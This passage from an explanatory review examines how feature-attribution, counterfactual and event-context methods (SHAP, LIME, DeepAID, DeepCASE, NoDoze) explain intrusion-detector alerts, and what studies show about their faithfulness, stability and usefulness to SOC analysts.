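Analysts must still reject wrong advice. In the worked example, misleading them on just over 2% of real alerts cancelled the savings on all the others. This condition may be the hardest to meet when 99 out of 100 alerts in the queue are harmless, because advice to close every alert would be right 99% of the time, and an analyst who checked that record would have good reason to trust it.

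## Explanations of the detector's score

Suppose a detector gives a new process on a server a score of 0.95 out of 1 and raises an alert. The process started at 2 a.m. and ran an encoded command, which is a command converted into a string of letters and digits. Attackers encode commands to hide what they do, and administrators do it to avoid trouble with quotation marks. An analyst might ask how much the start time and the encoding each contributed to the score.

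Feature attribution explains a score by assigning a number to each of the detector's inputs, or features. The most popular method is SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), and *Feature Attribution in 5G Intrusion Detection* (Uccello and Nadjm-Tehrani, 2025) calls it a de facto standard. LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) is commonly used alongside it. Other methods look for a change that would have prevented the alert, or for a similar event that the detector classifies as normal.

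### How SHAP divides a score

SHAP needs to know what the detector would have scored if some of the features had been missing. Suppose the scores are these:

| Encoded command | 2 a.m. start | Score |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | 0.05 |
| Yes | No | 0.45 |
| No | Yes | 0.25 |
| Yes | Yes | 0.95 |

The two features together raise the score by 0.90. The command alone adds 0.40 and the start time alone adds 0.20, so the remaining 0.30 appears only when both are present. Deciding which feature should get credit for that 0.30 is difficult.

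SHAP uses a rule from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among the players. It adds the features one at a time, in every possible order, and averages how much each one raises the score. If the command comes first, it raises the score by 0.40, and the start time then raises it by 0.95 − 0.45 = 0.50. If the start time comes first, it raises the score by 0.20, and the command then raises it by 0.95 − 0.25 = 0.70. The command's average is (0.40 + 0.70) ÷ 2 = 0.55, and the start time's is (0.50 + 0.20) ÷ 2 = 0.35. These sum to 0.90, the total rise in the score.

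For any number of features, the contribution of feature *i* is its Shapley value:

φ*ᵢ* = Σ [ |*S*|! × (|*F*| − |*S*| − 1)! ÷ |*F*|! ] × [ *f*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *f*(*S*) ]

*F* is the set of all features, and the sum runs over every subset *S* that leaves out feature *i*. *f*(*S*) is the score when only the features in *S* are present, so the second bracket is the amount *i* adds to that score. The first bracket is the share of all feature orderings in which exactly the features in *S* come before *i*. With two features, this share is one half for each *S*.

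One of Uccello and Nadjm-Tehrani's datasets has 478 features and therefore 2⁴⁷⁸ subsets, far too many to try. The survey *Explainable AI-based Intrusion Detection System for Industry 5.0* (2024) describes several methods that avoid trying them all. Kernel SHAP estimates the values from a sample of subsets, Tree SHAP uses the structure of models built from decision trees, and other versions suit neural networks and linear models.

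"Missing" also needs a definition, because most detectors require a value for every input. The software typically substitutes a reference value, such as zero or an average, and the choice affects the explanation. Suppose the reference is an ordinary process on a server where every job starts at 2 a.m. The start time then matches the reference and contributes nothing, while the command contributes 0.95 − 0.25 = 0.70. Both explanations are correct, but they compare the alert with different definitions of normal.

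Even an exact SHAP value is easy to misread. An analyst who sees 0.35 for the start time might subtract it from the total score and conclude that the same command would have scored 0.60 during the day. It would actually have scored 0.45, because all of the extra 0.30 from the combination would have disappeared. If the alert threshold were 0.50, she would wrongly think the detector would have raised the alert at any hour.

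### LIME and the choice of neighbourhood

LIME randomly changes the event's inputs to make many variants, and records the detector's score for each. It then fits a linear formula to the scores, giving more weight to variants that more closely resemble the original event. LIME presents the formula's coefficients as the explanation.

The two-feature case has only four variants, including the original. Suppose LIME gives the original a weight of 1, each variant with one feature removed a weight of ½, and the variant with neither feature a weight of ¼. The best-fitting formula then gives 0.60 to the command and 0.40 to the start time. Equal weights give 0.55 and 0.35, the same as SHAP. If the variant with neither feature gets almost no weight, the values are 0.70 and 0.50. The command ranks first under all three weightings, but in a detector with hundreds of features, small shifts like these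 can change which features reach the top ten.

Software with access to a neural network's internals can explain a score without generating random variants of the event. Integrated Gradients moves from a reference input to the actual event in small steps and adds up how strongly the score responds to each feature along the way. DeepLIFT compares each neuron's activity for the event with its activity for a reference input, then traces the differences back to the input features.

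### What would have prevented the alert

A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the inputs that would have reversed the verdict. With a threshold of 0.75, the alert would not have appeared if the process had started during the day (score 0.45) or had used a plain command (score 0.25). With a threshold of 0.40, only the plain command would have prevented it. Attributions don't depend on the threshold in this way.

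Counterfactual explanations are easy to read, and they avoid the mistake of subtracting one feature's contribution from the total score. But knowing that a process would not have raised an alert at noon gives the analyst no reason to think it is harmless, since an intruder could have run the same command then.

Uccello and Nadjm-Tehrani also tested their software VoTE-XAI, which looks for features that guarantee the alert whatever values the other features take. It starts with all the features and removes them one at a time. If the verdict holds for every possible value of the removed features, it leaves the latest one out; otherwise it puts it back. For the 2 a.m. process, the guarantee needs both features at a threshold of 0.75 but only the encoded command at 0.40.

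### Comparison with a normal event

Many detectors learn only from normal activity and have no model of an attack. *DeepAID* (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2021) argues that explanations for these detectors should show why an event doesn't count as normal. Kitsune, one of the systems studied in the paper, compresses a summary of network traffic and then reconstructs it. It reconstructs familiar traffic well, so a large error means the traffic is unusual.

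DeepAID searches for a reference event that Kitsune would accept as normal and that differs from the flagged event as little as possible. If *x°* is the flagged event and *x\** the reference, the task is to minimise

distance(*x\**, *x°*) + λ × (number of features that differ)

while keeping the reconstruction error of *x\** below the alert threshold. The constant λ sets how strongly the search favours a short explanation over a close match.

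DeepAID starts with a copy of the flagged event and adjusts the copy's features in the direction that best reduces the error without moving too far from the original. It then keeps the change to the feature with the greatest effect, restores the others, and repeats this up to 20 times. The explanation lists the resulting features, typically 5, 10 or 15, with their values in the flagged event and in the reference.

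Han and colleagues give the example of a machine that was infected with Mirai, malware that takes over devices and uses them to attack others, and was scanning its local network. DeepAID's list showed about 100,000 packets from one source in a five-second window, compared with 10,000 in the reference, and showed that the packets were almost identical in length. An analyst can use this more easily than a contribution of 0.55, because she can compare packet counts with what she knows of the machine.

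However, the reference is artificial and may not resemble any past event on the network. Han and colleagues also tried references from real training data, but these were poor at identifying the features that made an event abnormal, especially when the explanation had to be short.

Some of the results are also rather obvious. In a test on the logs of a file storage system, DeepAID explained an unusual sequence by replacing "Failed to transfer block" with a routine message, but an analyst would have noticed the failure by reading the log.

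### Two scripts with the same attribution

Suppose two scripts each run an encoded command at 2 a.m., one for an attacker and the other for nightly maintenance. If the detector's only inputs are the encoded command and the time, it gives both scripts a score of 0.95, and SHAP gives both the same contributions of 0.55 and 0.35. Any method that uses only the detector and its inputs will also treat them alike, apart from random variation. As with the two network scans, even faithful explanations don't help. If 1% of such alerts are real attacks, the chance that a given alert is one is still 1% after the analyst reads the explanation.

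The explanation can still help an analyst who knows something the detector doesn't. Suppose a maintenance job on the server runs an encoded command at 2 a.m. every night, and she knows this. If only the encoded command and the hour contributed to the score, the job accounts for everything the detector found suspicious, and she only needs to confirm that the job ran the command. If a connection to an unfamiliar address also contributed heavily, the job doesn't fully explain the alert, and she should keep looking. In both cases she decides by comparing the features in the explanation with what she knows about the job. A list of the unusual inputs without any numbers would help her almost as much.

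Attackers try to create this kind of resemblance. *Carbon Filter* (2024), which describes a system for sorting alerts, notes that attackers use legitimate software for malicious purposes and give malicious programs the names of legitimate ones. It concludes that a command line alone can't justify closing an alert.

*Forensic-Oriented Intrusion Detection Using Synthetic Network Traffic Data and Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns investigators that SHAP values can support a forensic report but cannot prove that somebody acted with malicious intent, because they measure a statistical relationship between the inputs and the prediction. *Beyond Detection Accuracy* (2026) similarly cautions that neither SHAP nor LIME shows that a feature is causally relevant. For example, a start time of 2 a.m. may raise the score only because the attacks in the training data happened to come at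 night.

### Errors that attributions expose

Attributions are more useful when the detector has measured something wrongly or learned the wrong lesson, as with the furniture shop's "drop table" alerts.

Han and colleagues found a less obvious error in Kitsune. Some of its false positives had extremely large reconstruction errors, so they looked at DeepAID's explanations. One listed a correlation coefficient of about 10²⁸, where the reference value was 1. A correlation coefficient can't be larger than 1, so the calculation had to be wrong. Kitsune's code used an approximation for these features, and when Han and colleagues replaced it with the exact calculation, false positives on the Mirai traffic fell from 1,556 to 79. True detections fell only from 66,597 to 66,476.

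This is probably the clearest benefit of a score explanation in the research, and it required no knowledge of the network. But the person using the explanation could read and correct the source code. An analyst closing alerts one at a time would have seen the same absurd number repeatedly and could only have reported it. Once the code was fixed, explanations on later alerts would have been no further help with this error.

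Attributions can also show that a detector relies on accidental features of its training data. Warnecke, Arp and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods for Deep Learning in Security*, examined four neural networks and found such features in all of them. The network for malicious PDF files relied mainly on JavaScript, which was present in 88% of the malicious files and 6% of the harmless ones. JavaScript is a sensible feature to use, though an attacker can easily get around it, but the network also used the number of US letter-sized boxes in the document. A network that looked for security flaws in source code gave weight to semicolons and brackets.

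Such findings don't always require expertise in machine learning. In *More Questions than Answers*, Suh, Li and colleagues (2024) added SHAP and LIME to a tool that judges whether a Python file contains machine-learning code. One user asked whether the model should be relying on "def" and "print", which are common in Python programs. Although this tool doesn't detect threats, a security analyst could raise the same objection to a detector.

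Uccello and Nadjm-Tehrani looked for signs of false positives more systematically. Their model, built from decision trees, produced 37 false positives on test traffic from a 5G network. The explanations for real attacks tended to combine the volume and shape of the traffic with features of its route and of the handshake that opens a connection. The explanations for the false positives lacked the route and handshake features. Uccello and Nadjm-Tehrani suggest that the false positives were harmless bursts of traffic that resembled attempts to overload a server, and that an expert could use this difference in the explanations to give such alerts lower priority.

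This result is promising but preliminary. The researchers already knew which alerts were false when they looked for the pattern, and they did not report using it to sort new alerts. The test data were also very different from a SOC's queue, since about 60% of the traffic was malicious and only 37 of 147,343 alerts were false. At the model's false-positive rate of 0.04%, the earlier example network would get nearly 390 false alerts a day, from a much wider variety of harmless activity than the 37 in the test.

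### Tests of faithfulness

To test whether an explanation is faithful, researchers usually remove the features it ranks highest and measure how much the score falls. A large fall suggests that the detector relied on those features.

A related test removes groups of features and measures the correlation between the sum of their attributions and the drop in the score. In the two-feature case, the start time has an attribution of 0.35, and removing it lowers the score by 0.50. The command has an attribution of 0.55, and removing it lowers the score by 0.70. Removing both lowers the score by 0.90, which equals the sum of their attributions. The correlation is 0.99, although the first two drops each exceed the attribution by 0.15. A high correlation therefore means that larger attributions go with larger effects, but the attributions may still differ from the sizes of those effects.

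Warnecke and colleagues used the first kind of test on their PDF and source-code networks and on two detectors of Android malware. Kalakoti, Bahşi and colleagues (2025) used the second in *Evaluating explainable AI for deep learning-based network intrusion detection system alert classification*. They explained a neural network that predicted whether analysts at the SOC of Tallinn University of Technology had labelled real alerts important or irrelevant. *Protocol-Aware Auditing of Domain-Blind Feature Attribution in Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) also measures correlations, on detectors for four network datasets.

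| Models tested | LIME | SHAP | Integrated Gradients | DeepLIFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malware and code-flaw detectors, 2019 (lower is better) | 0.58 | 0.82 | 0.43 | not tested |
| Alert sorting in Tallinn, 2025 (higher is better) | 0.42 | 0.40 | 0.18 | 0.76 |
| Neural-network intrusion detectors, usual settings, 2026 (higher is better) | 0.28 | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.51 |
| The same detectors, with settings that respect network protocols, 2026 (higher is better) | −0.07 | 0.62 | 0.43 | 0.54 |

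The 2019 row can be compared with the others by ranking, but not by the size of the numbers. Integrated Gradients was the best method in 2019 and the worst in Tallinn. SHAP was the worst of the three in 2019 but the best in 2026. Some of this may be because Warnecke and colleagues used the sampling version of SHAP and Kalakoti and colleagues used one designed for neural networks. A SOC still has to test a method on its own detector rather than choose it because it ranked first in another study.

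The last two rows show how much depends on the choice of variants. LIME normally changes each feature independently, so it can create impossible traffic, such as a connection with a thousand bytes but no packets. It fits its formula to the detector's scores for this traffic too, although those scores are of little interest. *Protocol-Aware Auditing* compares ordinary LIME with a version that uses the rules of network traffic to generate variants and repairs any that break them. LIME's faithfulness score changed sign in 5 of 12 comparisons, including all four for deep neural networks. The two versions differ in both sampling and repairs, so the comparison can't show which made the difference.

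Kalakoti and colleagues also asked the SOC's analysts which five features mattered most when they judged an alert. On average, DeepLIFT's top features included 68% of the analysts' choices, and Integrated Gradients' included 34%. Kalakoti and colleagues consider this evidence of reliability, but it is at best indirect evidence of faithfulness, because a detector may well rely on features no analyst would choose. An explanation that correctly attributed a detector's score to the words "drop table" or a correlation of 10²⁸ would do badly on this test, yet it would be more useful than one that repeated what the analysts already believed.

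### Stability and agreement

An analyst who opens the same alert twice should see the same explanation. Warnecke and colleagues ran each method three times on the same inputs and compared the top ten features. Integrated Gradients gave identical results every time. On the PDF detector, LIME's lists shared 45% of their features, and SHAP's shared 41%. On one of the Android detectors, which reads programs of up to 520,000 instructions, they compared the top 50 features instead, and SHAP's lists shared less than 1%.

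The methods' results varied because they relied on random samples, and LIME's contained only 500 variants. Larger samples should reduce the variation but take longer to compute. By 2026 the problem was less widespread. *Protocol-Aware Auditing* found that ordinary LIME gave the same top features on every run in 6 of its 12 settings, while the tested versions of SHAP, Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT did so in all their settings. A repeatable explanation can still be unfaithful, because a method can make the same mistake every time.

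It is less clear whether similar alerts should have similar explanations, because a detector can classify two alerts the same way for different reasons, and faithful explanations would then have to differ. Uccello and Nadjm-Tehrani found that SHAP values varied widely within one type of attack. For a flood of connection requests, the contribution of the average packet size ranged from 1.05 to 8.28. They treat this variation as a weakness of SHAP, and it would make it harder for analysts to learn what a typical explanation looks like.

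They also found large disagreements between SHAP and VoTE-XAI. For one kind of port scan, a counter in the replies' packet headers appeared in 97% of VoTE-XAI's explanations, while SHAP gave it zero contribution. This doesn't prove either method wrong, because they measure different things. Suppose the detector in the two-script example would have ignored the process if a known company had signed it. The process and the reference process are both unsigned, so the missing signature contributes nothing to the rise in the score and SHAP gives it zero. VoTE-XAI has to include it, because a signature would have prevented the alert.

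Analysts who see both answers on one screen may not appreciate the difference. Suh and colleagues displayed SHAP and LIME together, hoping that two methods would be more reliable than one. In some files, SHAP marked a word as strong support for the model's verdict and LIME marked the same word as strong evidence against it, which left users confused. (These were early impressions from demonstrations rather than a formal experiment.)

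*Explainable Adaptive Zero Trust Framework for AWS with Adversarial Robustness Evaluation* (2026) reports much better agreement for a detector of suspicious cloud activity, with LIME and SHAP choosing the same top three features in 91.4% of 500 cases. The figure is hard to interpret because the paper also describes its SHAP software as incompatible with the model that made those 500 decisions. Even real agreement would be weak evidence of faithfulness, since both methods rely on impossible variants and may share the same errors.

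The length of these explanations is a more practical problem. On Uccello and Nadjm-Tehrani's dataset of 478 features, SHAP found 59 to 90 features that raised each alert's score, and VoTE-XAI's shortest guarantees contained 27 to 41. An analyst can't check that many in a ten-minute triage, so a product would have to cut the list. A SHAP list cut to ten features still shows the largest contributions, but cutting a 30-feature VoTE-XAI explanation to ten removes its guarantee.

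Computing time matters much less. In the same study, SHAP took about 0.03 seconds per alert, and LIME with the protocol rules took about 1.7 seconds. Even at the slower rate, 1,010 alerts would take less than half an hour of computer time.

### Filtering alerts by their explanations

If reading explanations takes too long, software could use them to group alerts instead. Alerts with similar explanations may have the same cause, so once an analyst has identified one as harmless, a program could close the others in that group.

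*Detection, Explanation and Filtering of Cyber Attacks Combining Symbolic and Sub-Symbolic Methods* (Himmelhuber, Dold and colleagues, 2022) tested a version of this on a small model factory at Siemens, with a conveyor belt, sensors and several computers. A neural network learned the factory's normal activity and flagged departures from it. A second program compared suspicious events with normal ones and learned 16 readable rules, such as "Network Scan is something whose port is 22". A filter then kept the alerts that matched at least one of these rules and discarded the rest.

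The network had raised 105 alerts, of which 64 were real and 41 false. The filter kept all 64 real alerts and only 14 false ones, so precision rose from 61% to 82%.

They then tried a stricter filter. For each alert, another program identified which parts of the data had influenced the network's decision, and the filter discarded the alert if the readable rule didn't overlap with those parts at all. Only 3 false alerts survived, but the filter also discarded 25 of the 64 real ones. An analyst would have 11 fewer false alerts to check than with the first filter, which saves $110 at $10 a check. The stricter filter would therefore be worth using only if missing a real alert cost less than about $4.40. Himmelhuber and colleagues suggest using the overlap to prioritise alerts instead of discarding them, which is clearly better.

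The 25 lost alerts also raise a question about faithfulness. In each case, a readable rule fitted a real attack but didn't overlap with the data that had apparently driven the network's decision. An analyst might have found the rule convincing even though it wasn't the reason for the alert.

Even the first filter's result may not carry over to a working factory. The researchers staged the attacks, and they don't report a test on later data. The port 22 rule worked because the model factory rarely used that port in the ways the attacks did, but administrators elsewhere use it every day to manage machines remotely. The filter would also discard any attack that none of the 16 rules described, although organisations use anomaly detectors largely to catch attacks that nobody has described yet.

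Han and colleagues built a filter that learns from analysts' labels. When DeepAID explains an alert, the analyst labels the alert, for example as "port scan" or "normal". The filter divides the range of each feature into 20 intervals and records which intervals the explanation fell into, in order of importance. A later alert with a similar pattern receives the same label.

Kitsune alone flagged about 8% of normal traffic. After the researchers added rules from ten false positives, that rate fell to between 0% and 2.2%, depending on the length of the explanations and the number of attack types. The share of attacks detected rose from about 97% to nearly 100%.

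These results are remarkable, but they come from standard research datasets, with the datasets' own labels used in place of analysts' verdicts. They therefore don't show how the filter would perform if an analyst mistook an attack for maintenance. The filter also used 200 labelled examples of each type of attack, which few SOCs could supply. Ten examples were enough to remove nearly all the false positives, which suggests that the normal traffic was repetitive.

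Two results suggest that performance would drop on less familiar data. With ten attack types and the longest explanations, the filter's F1 score for naming the type (where 1 is perfect) was 0.998 on its training examples and 0.90 on other examples from the same datasets. An ordinary neural network trained for comparison flagged 0.3% of normal traffic with five attack types, but 33% with ten. If results change this much within one set of benchmarks, they could change at least as much on another company's network.

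Ndichu and colleagues recommend a more demanding test, which is to build the filter on, say, the first 70% of alerts, try it on the last 30%, and report how its performance declines over time. This matters because networks change, as the sharp fall in NCSA's daily alerts shows. Neither the Siemens result nor DeepAID's comes from such a test, so it is unknown how much of the gain would last.

Testing in chronological order would still not solve the problem of the two scripts. If an analyst labels the maintenance script's alert as normal, a filter that relies on attributions will close the attacker's alert too, because their attributions are identical, and nobody will look at the schedule. Such a filter is in effect an exclusion, with the same cost threshold and the same risk that attackers learn what it lets through.

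*Carbon Filter* takes more precautions, although it groups alerts by their features rather than by attributions. It groups alerts with similar command lines, then checks 28 other features, including the program's reputation, its digital signature and the user's name. It treats an alert as false only if all 28 features are consistent with earlier alerts in the group. When somebody finds a malicious alert in a group, the system stops closing that group's alerts automatically, but people are less likely to find a malicious alert once the system has closed it.

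## Explanations of the event behind the alert

An event explanation describes the activity behind an alert, including context the analyst would otherwise have to look up, such as the maintenance schedule needed to tell a routine nightly script from an attacker's. SHAP, LIME and similar methods instead explain why the model flagged the activity.

Rastogi, Pant and colleagues (2025), in *Too Much to Trust?*, illustrate the difference with a log entry that records a failed password for an invalid user called "admin". SHAP would give high values to "invalid user", "admin" and the address the attempt came from. They would prefer an explanation that tells the analyst that the same address has tried to log in to several machines, that "admin" is not a valid user on this one, and that the pattern matches a password-guessing campaign reported elsewhere.

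If the attempt came from an administrator's old script that still used a deleted account, SHAP would produce the same list. To close the alert, the analyst needs to know that the script exists and runs from that address, and that somebody is responsible for it. The main exception is an alert caused by a detector error, which the list can reveal.

Practitioners also distinguish between checking the model and understanding the event. For *Everybody's Got ML, Tell Me What Else You Have*, Mink, Benkraouda and colleagues (2023) interviewed 18 people who use, build or manage security tools, and asked them about four kinds of explanation. Ten said they would use explanations to check whether the model was right, and nine to understand the event. Some thought highlighted features or similar past cases could help them understand the event, but nobody said this about the model's confidence. One manager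 compared a machine-learning alert to a car's check-engine light, which shows that something is wrong but not what.

### Asset records and past alerts

The simplest event explanation is a few facts from other records: what the machine does, who owns it, which changes the organisation has approved, and what analysts decided about similar alerts. Software can fetch these without machine learning. A note that the address belongs to the company's vulnerability scanner, which runs every Tuesday, is much more common among harmless alerts than among attacks, and could easily be ten times as common. An analyst needs evidence that strong to close an alert safely in a queue where 1% of alerts are real attacks.

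The method needs records, and nobody had kept any for the test scanner at NCSA. Records also describe what a machine is supposed to do, so if an intruder takes over a scanner, the intruder's scans can still look benign.

Mink and colleagues' participants liked the idea of seeing similar past alerts, which 16 of them thought would help. But they wanted the examples to be relevant. One manager asked for alerts no older than 90 to 120 days, because attackers' campaigns change, and a developer warned that examples from outside the organisation had confused people.

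A security engineer also wanted to see how colleagues had handled similar alerts. If 50 experienced analysts had given an alert low priority, the engineer would move on to something else. This would save time, but it could also spread one analyst's mistake. If each analyst sees the earlier verdicts, 49 of the 50 may have followed the first analyst's judgement instead of making their own.

### DeepCASE: the events that came before

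Sometimes an event is ambiguous on its own but clear as part of a sequence. *DEEPCASE* (Van Ede, Aghakhani and colleagues, 2022) describes a machine that visits a newly registered website, downloads data over a connection with a self-signed certificate, receives a compressed program and then contacts a server at regular intervals. Each step could be harmless, since start-ups launch new websites, developers use self-signed certificates, vendors compress their software and ordinary programs check for updates. Together, the four look like an infection from a phishing email.

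DeepCASE takes each security event along with up to ten earlier events from the same device in the past day. A neural network predicts the latest event from the earlier ones, giving each earlier event a weight, called attention. The weights add up to 1 and indicate which earlier events are related to the latest one and which merely happened around the same time. DeepCASE uses only the weights, not the prediction, because the latest event has already happened.

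DeepCASE then compares sequences by adding up the differences between their weights. Suppose that on one machine, a suspicious download (weight 0.60) and a compressed program (0.40) come before regular contact with a server. On another machine, the same two events have weights of 0.57 and 0.43. The distance is 0.03 + 0.03 = 0.06, which is under the limit of 0.1, so the sequences count as similar. A clustering algorithm joins similar sequences into groups of at least five.

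An analyst reads perhaps ten sequences from each group and gives the whole group the highest risk level she finds. DeepCASE then gives that level to new events that match the group. If the network predicts the wrong event, the system searches for weights that would have made the actual event likely. If it finds none, or if too few similar sequences exist to form a group, it leaves the event to an analyst.

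Van Ede and colleagues tested DeepCASE on 10.5 million events from 20 international organisations, collected over five months from about 388,000 devices. They simulated the analysts' work using risk levels already in the records. In the first month, DeepCASE put 94% of 2 million events into 1,642 groups. Analysts would have had to read ten sequences from each group and every ungrouped event, about 127,000 items in total, which reduced their work by 93.6%. In the later months, DeepCASE labelled 87% of events automatically and reduced the total work by 90.5%.

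These percentages are relative to an analyst reading every event, which no SOC would attempt. About three-quarters of the events were informational. Simply showing repeats of the same event once a day reduced the work by 88%, although it gave 1.34% of events too low a risk level. The test covered about 7 million events after the first month, so a 90.5% reduction still leaves roughly 270 a day for each organisation, more than the 240 that the five analysts in the earlier example could open.

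The reduction also treats every automatically labeled event as requiring no work, even when the label is "attack". DeepCASE put about 164,000 events into its two highest risk levels, and only 10% of them belonged there. Most of the others were informational. Analysts would still have to deal with these, though they could handle many of them in batches.

The system was much better at avoiding the opposite error, rating an event too low. It did this for only 47 of the 6.1 million events it labelled automatically. Most of the 6.1 million were harmless, so a fairer measure is the error rate among the 35,000 events of medium risk or higher. The system underrated 44 of these, or 0.13%, far below the 2% of misjudged attacks that cancelled the savings in the earlier worked example.

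However, this depends on analysts labelling the groups correctly. One group in seven contained events with different risk levels, and these mixed groups held a third of all grouped events. With ten samples, an analyst has about an 85% chance of finding the highest risk level in a mixed group. Raising that chance to 95% would require 95 samples.

DeepCASE also helps little when no other events precede an attack. One of its errors involved the first detection of a backdoor called Bladabindi, which had no events before it. DeepCASE would have had the same problem with the NCSA attack that produced only one alert.

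This kind of explanation falls somewhere between the two kinds. The analyst sees other events on the device, which attribution for a single alert wouldn't show her. But the weights come from a network trained to predict events rather than recognise attacks, and they don't show that one event caused another. To establish cause, she needs a record of what each program did.

### NoDoze: what each process started or touched

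A provenance graph records which process started which, and which files and network connections each process read or wrote. An analyst can follow it backwards from an alert to find the cause, or forwards to find the effects.

*NODOZE* (Hassan, Guo and colleagues, 2019) gives an example from an exercise with the WannaCry ransomware. A receptionist looking for PDF software downloads malware, which connects to other computers in the company. Her computer slows down, so a technician runs a diagnostic tool on it, and the tool also connects to another machine. The detector raises an alert for each connection, and the two alerts look much the same.

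The two connections have very different histories. The first came from a program somebody downloaded from an unfamiliar website and led to a process that encrypted files. The second came from a script in the company's own software repository and led to a few routine commands for reading a report. This is the same problem as the two scripts, but here the analyst has enough information to solve it.

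NoDoze automates the comparison by measuring how unusual each chain of events is. For every step in a chain, such as a process writing to a file, it consults a database of past activity across the organisation and calculates

*M* = (times this source did this to this destination) ÷ (times this source did this to any destination)

It multiplies *M* by two more numbers between 0 and 1. IN reflects how rarely the source receives new information, and OUT reflects how rarely the destination sends any. For a process, each is the share of days without a new connection of that kind. A process that always sends data and suddenly receives some therefore looks suspicious. The score for a chain of steps is

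anomaly = 1 − product over all steps of (IN × *M* × OUT)

If IN and OUT are 1 throughout and the three steps in the diagnostic tool's chain have *M* values of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.9, the product is 0.65 and the anomaly score is 0.35. In the malware's chain, the Windows print service starts a program that reads and writes many files, which had never happened at the company. *M* is 0 for that step, so the product is 0 and the score is 1. Longer chains tend to score higher because their products include more numbers below 1, and NoDoze corrects for this with a factor estimated from known false alerts.

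Finally, NoDoze ranks the alerts, discards those below a threshold, and draws a small graph of the most unusual chains for each remaining alert. On the day of the WannaCry exercise, a full graph contained about 2,000 items on average. NoDoze's graphs for real attacks were about a hundredth the size of a conventional tool's, small enough for an analyst to read.

Hassan and colleagues tested NoDoze at NEC Labs America on five days of activity, about a billion system events, which produced 364 alerts, some from 10 staged advanced attacks and 40 malware simulations. They estimate that NoDoze removed 84% of the false alarms and saved analysts over 90 hours a week. (The conference's page for *NoDoze* gives 86%.) If each staged case produced one alert and NoDoze kept them all, false alerts fell from 314 to about 50, and precision rose from 14% to about 50%. In a queue with 1% precision, the same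 reduction would raise precision to only about 6%, even if NoDoze kept every real attack.

The method also treats unusual activity as suspicious. On the new backup program's first day, nobody at the company has run it before, so some step in its chain has an *M* of 0, and the alert gets the highest possible score however ordinary everything else is. The graph would help the analyst by showing who installed the program and what it read, but it wouldn't show the change request that would let her close the alert.

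Mistaking an attack for normal activity is more dangerous than the opposite error. Hassan and colleagues assume that every attack involves at least one unusual event and that nobody has tampered with the logs. They exclude attackers who deliberately imitate normal activity. The malicious 3CX app might have been missed even without such imitation. If an organisation had it on hundreds of machines that all contacted the same server every day, that connection would soon have looked normal in the database.

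Computing provenance can also take over a minute per alert, according to *Carbon Filter*. At one minute each, a SOC with 1,010 alerts a day could manage on one computer, but NCSA's 13,800 unblocked alerts a day would keep about ten busy around the clock. Many organisations also have devices that don't record process activity, which is why van Ede and colleagues designed DeepCASE to work without it.

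### What practitioners ask for

Rastogi and colleagues surveyed 248 SOC staff and interviewed 24 (nine in Tier 1, eleven in Tier 2 and four in Tier 3). The interviewees mostly wanted explanations of the event. They asked for a short summary, the suspicious address or domain, and a recommended next step. One said that an explanation of the algorithm "slows me down". Another complained that a popular detection product lacked context about the organisation, such as the value of a machine or a user's normal behaviour.

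They also wanted software to connect related alerts into a story, because otherwise analysts must work out themselves whether several alerts belong to one attack. Experienced staff found step-by-step advice less useful than beginners did. Rastogi and colleagues therefore propose showing a summary first, with logs and attributions available for those who want them.

Explaining an alert as a story can introduce errors that a list of facts can't. Rastogi and colleagues give an example with three log entries: a failed password for "admin", then "admin" gaining full control of the machine with the command su, then an outgoing connection. Their model explanation describes this as "initial brute-force access" followed by a possible theft of data, but the entries show only one failed password and no successful login. It also assigns the sequence to a technique involving the Windows command shell,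 although su is a Unix command. An analyst who believed the story might look for a guessed password when the intruder, if there was one, got in some other way.

Participants in Mink and colleagues' study worried about this kind of error. One engineer imagined an analyst closing a real attack because the explanation had made it look like a false positive. Others feared that explanations would create more work because analysts would still investigate before acting. Only two of the 18 participants were security analysts by job title and seven were managers, so their wishes may differ from those of people who triage alerts all day.

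Rastogi and colleagues summarise their interviews in a "trust–explainability curve". Trust is low when an alert comes with no explanation, rises with a moderate amount of detail and falls again when there is too much. To plot the curve, the researchers divided the interviews into short statements, coded each one for how much trust and how much detail it described, and calculated average trust scores from 1 to 5 for low, medium and high complexity. The curve is plausible, but it is based on how people talked about trust and doesn't measure how much detail helped analysts reach the right decision.

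The difference matters because participants were willing to accept less accurate systems if the explanations seemed relevant and backed by evidence. One analyst reasoned that extra information that was right 60% of the time would still save time 60% of the time, and that analysts would learn from experience when it was wrong. This ignores the consequences of wrong information the other 40% of the time, and experience may not help much, because an analyst who dismisses an alert about a real attack often never finds out.

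The paper also describes a pilot in which analysts triaged ten alerts. With explanations adapted to the analysts' role, the average time fell from 4.1 minutes to 3.3. Their trust matched the model's confidence 82% of the time, compared with 64% for basic explanations. That is an odd measure of success, since an analyst who trusted a confident but wrong model would score well on it.

### Whether analysts can explain their own decisions

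If closing an alert requires knowing what happened, an analyst who closes one correctly should be able to explain why. Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026) tested this at a SOC in German-speaking Europe in *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?* They had searched 257 documents for earlier research on the question and found only one study that came close to addressing it.

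Twelve of the SOC's full-time analysts each had 30 minutes to judge six cases from the SOC's past alerts, using their normal tools and the database of the organisation's machines. They decided whether each alarm was true or false and wrote down why. Three reviewers then judged the reasons, and rejected answers such as "everything is normal" and any reason given for a wrong decision.

| Case | Researchers' verdict | Correct decisions (of 12) | Correct explanations |
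|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Scheduled vulnerability scan | False alarm | 12 | 8 |
| 2. Developers' outgoing traffic | False alarm | 11 | 1 |
| 3. Blocked contact with an attacker's server | True alarm | 9 | 5 |
| 4. Windows connectivity checks | False alarm | 9 | 2 |
| 5. Repeated transmissions on Wi-Fi | False alarm | 9 | 3 |
| 6. Quarantined PowerShell script | True alarm | 10 | 4 |

The analysts made 60 correct decisions out of 72, or 83%. They got nine wrong and skipped three. But only 22 of the correct decisions came with a correct explanation. Another 35 had an explanation that was wrong or too vague, and three had none.

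Moosmann and colleagues give three percentages for this result. The 22 decisions are 31% of all 72 and 37% of the 60 correct ones. The third figure, in the abstract, is 39% of "the provided explanations", which matches 22 of the 57 correct decisions that came with any explanation. The case-by-case figures add up to 23, so there seems to be a small counting error, but it makes little difference.

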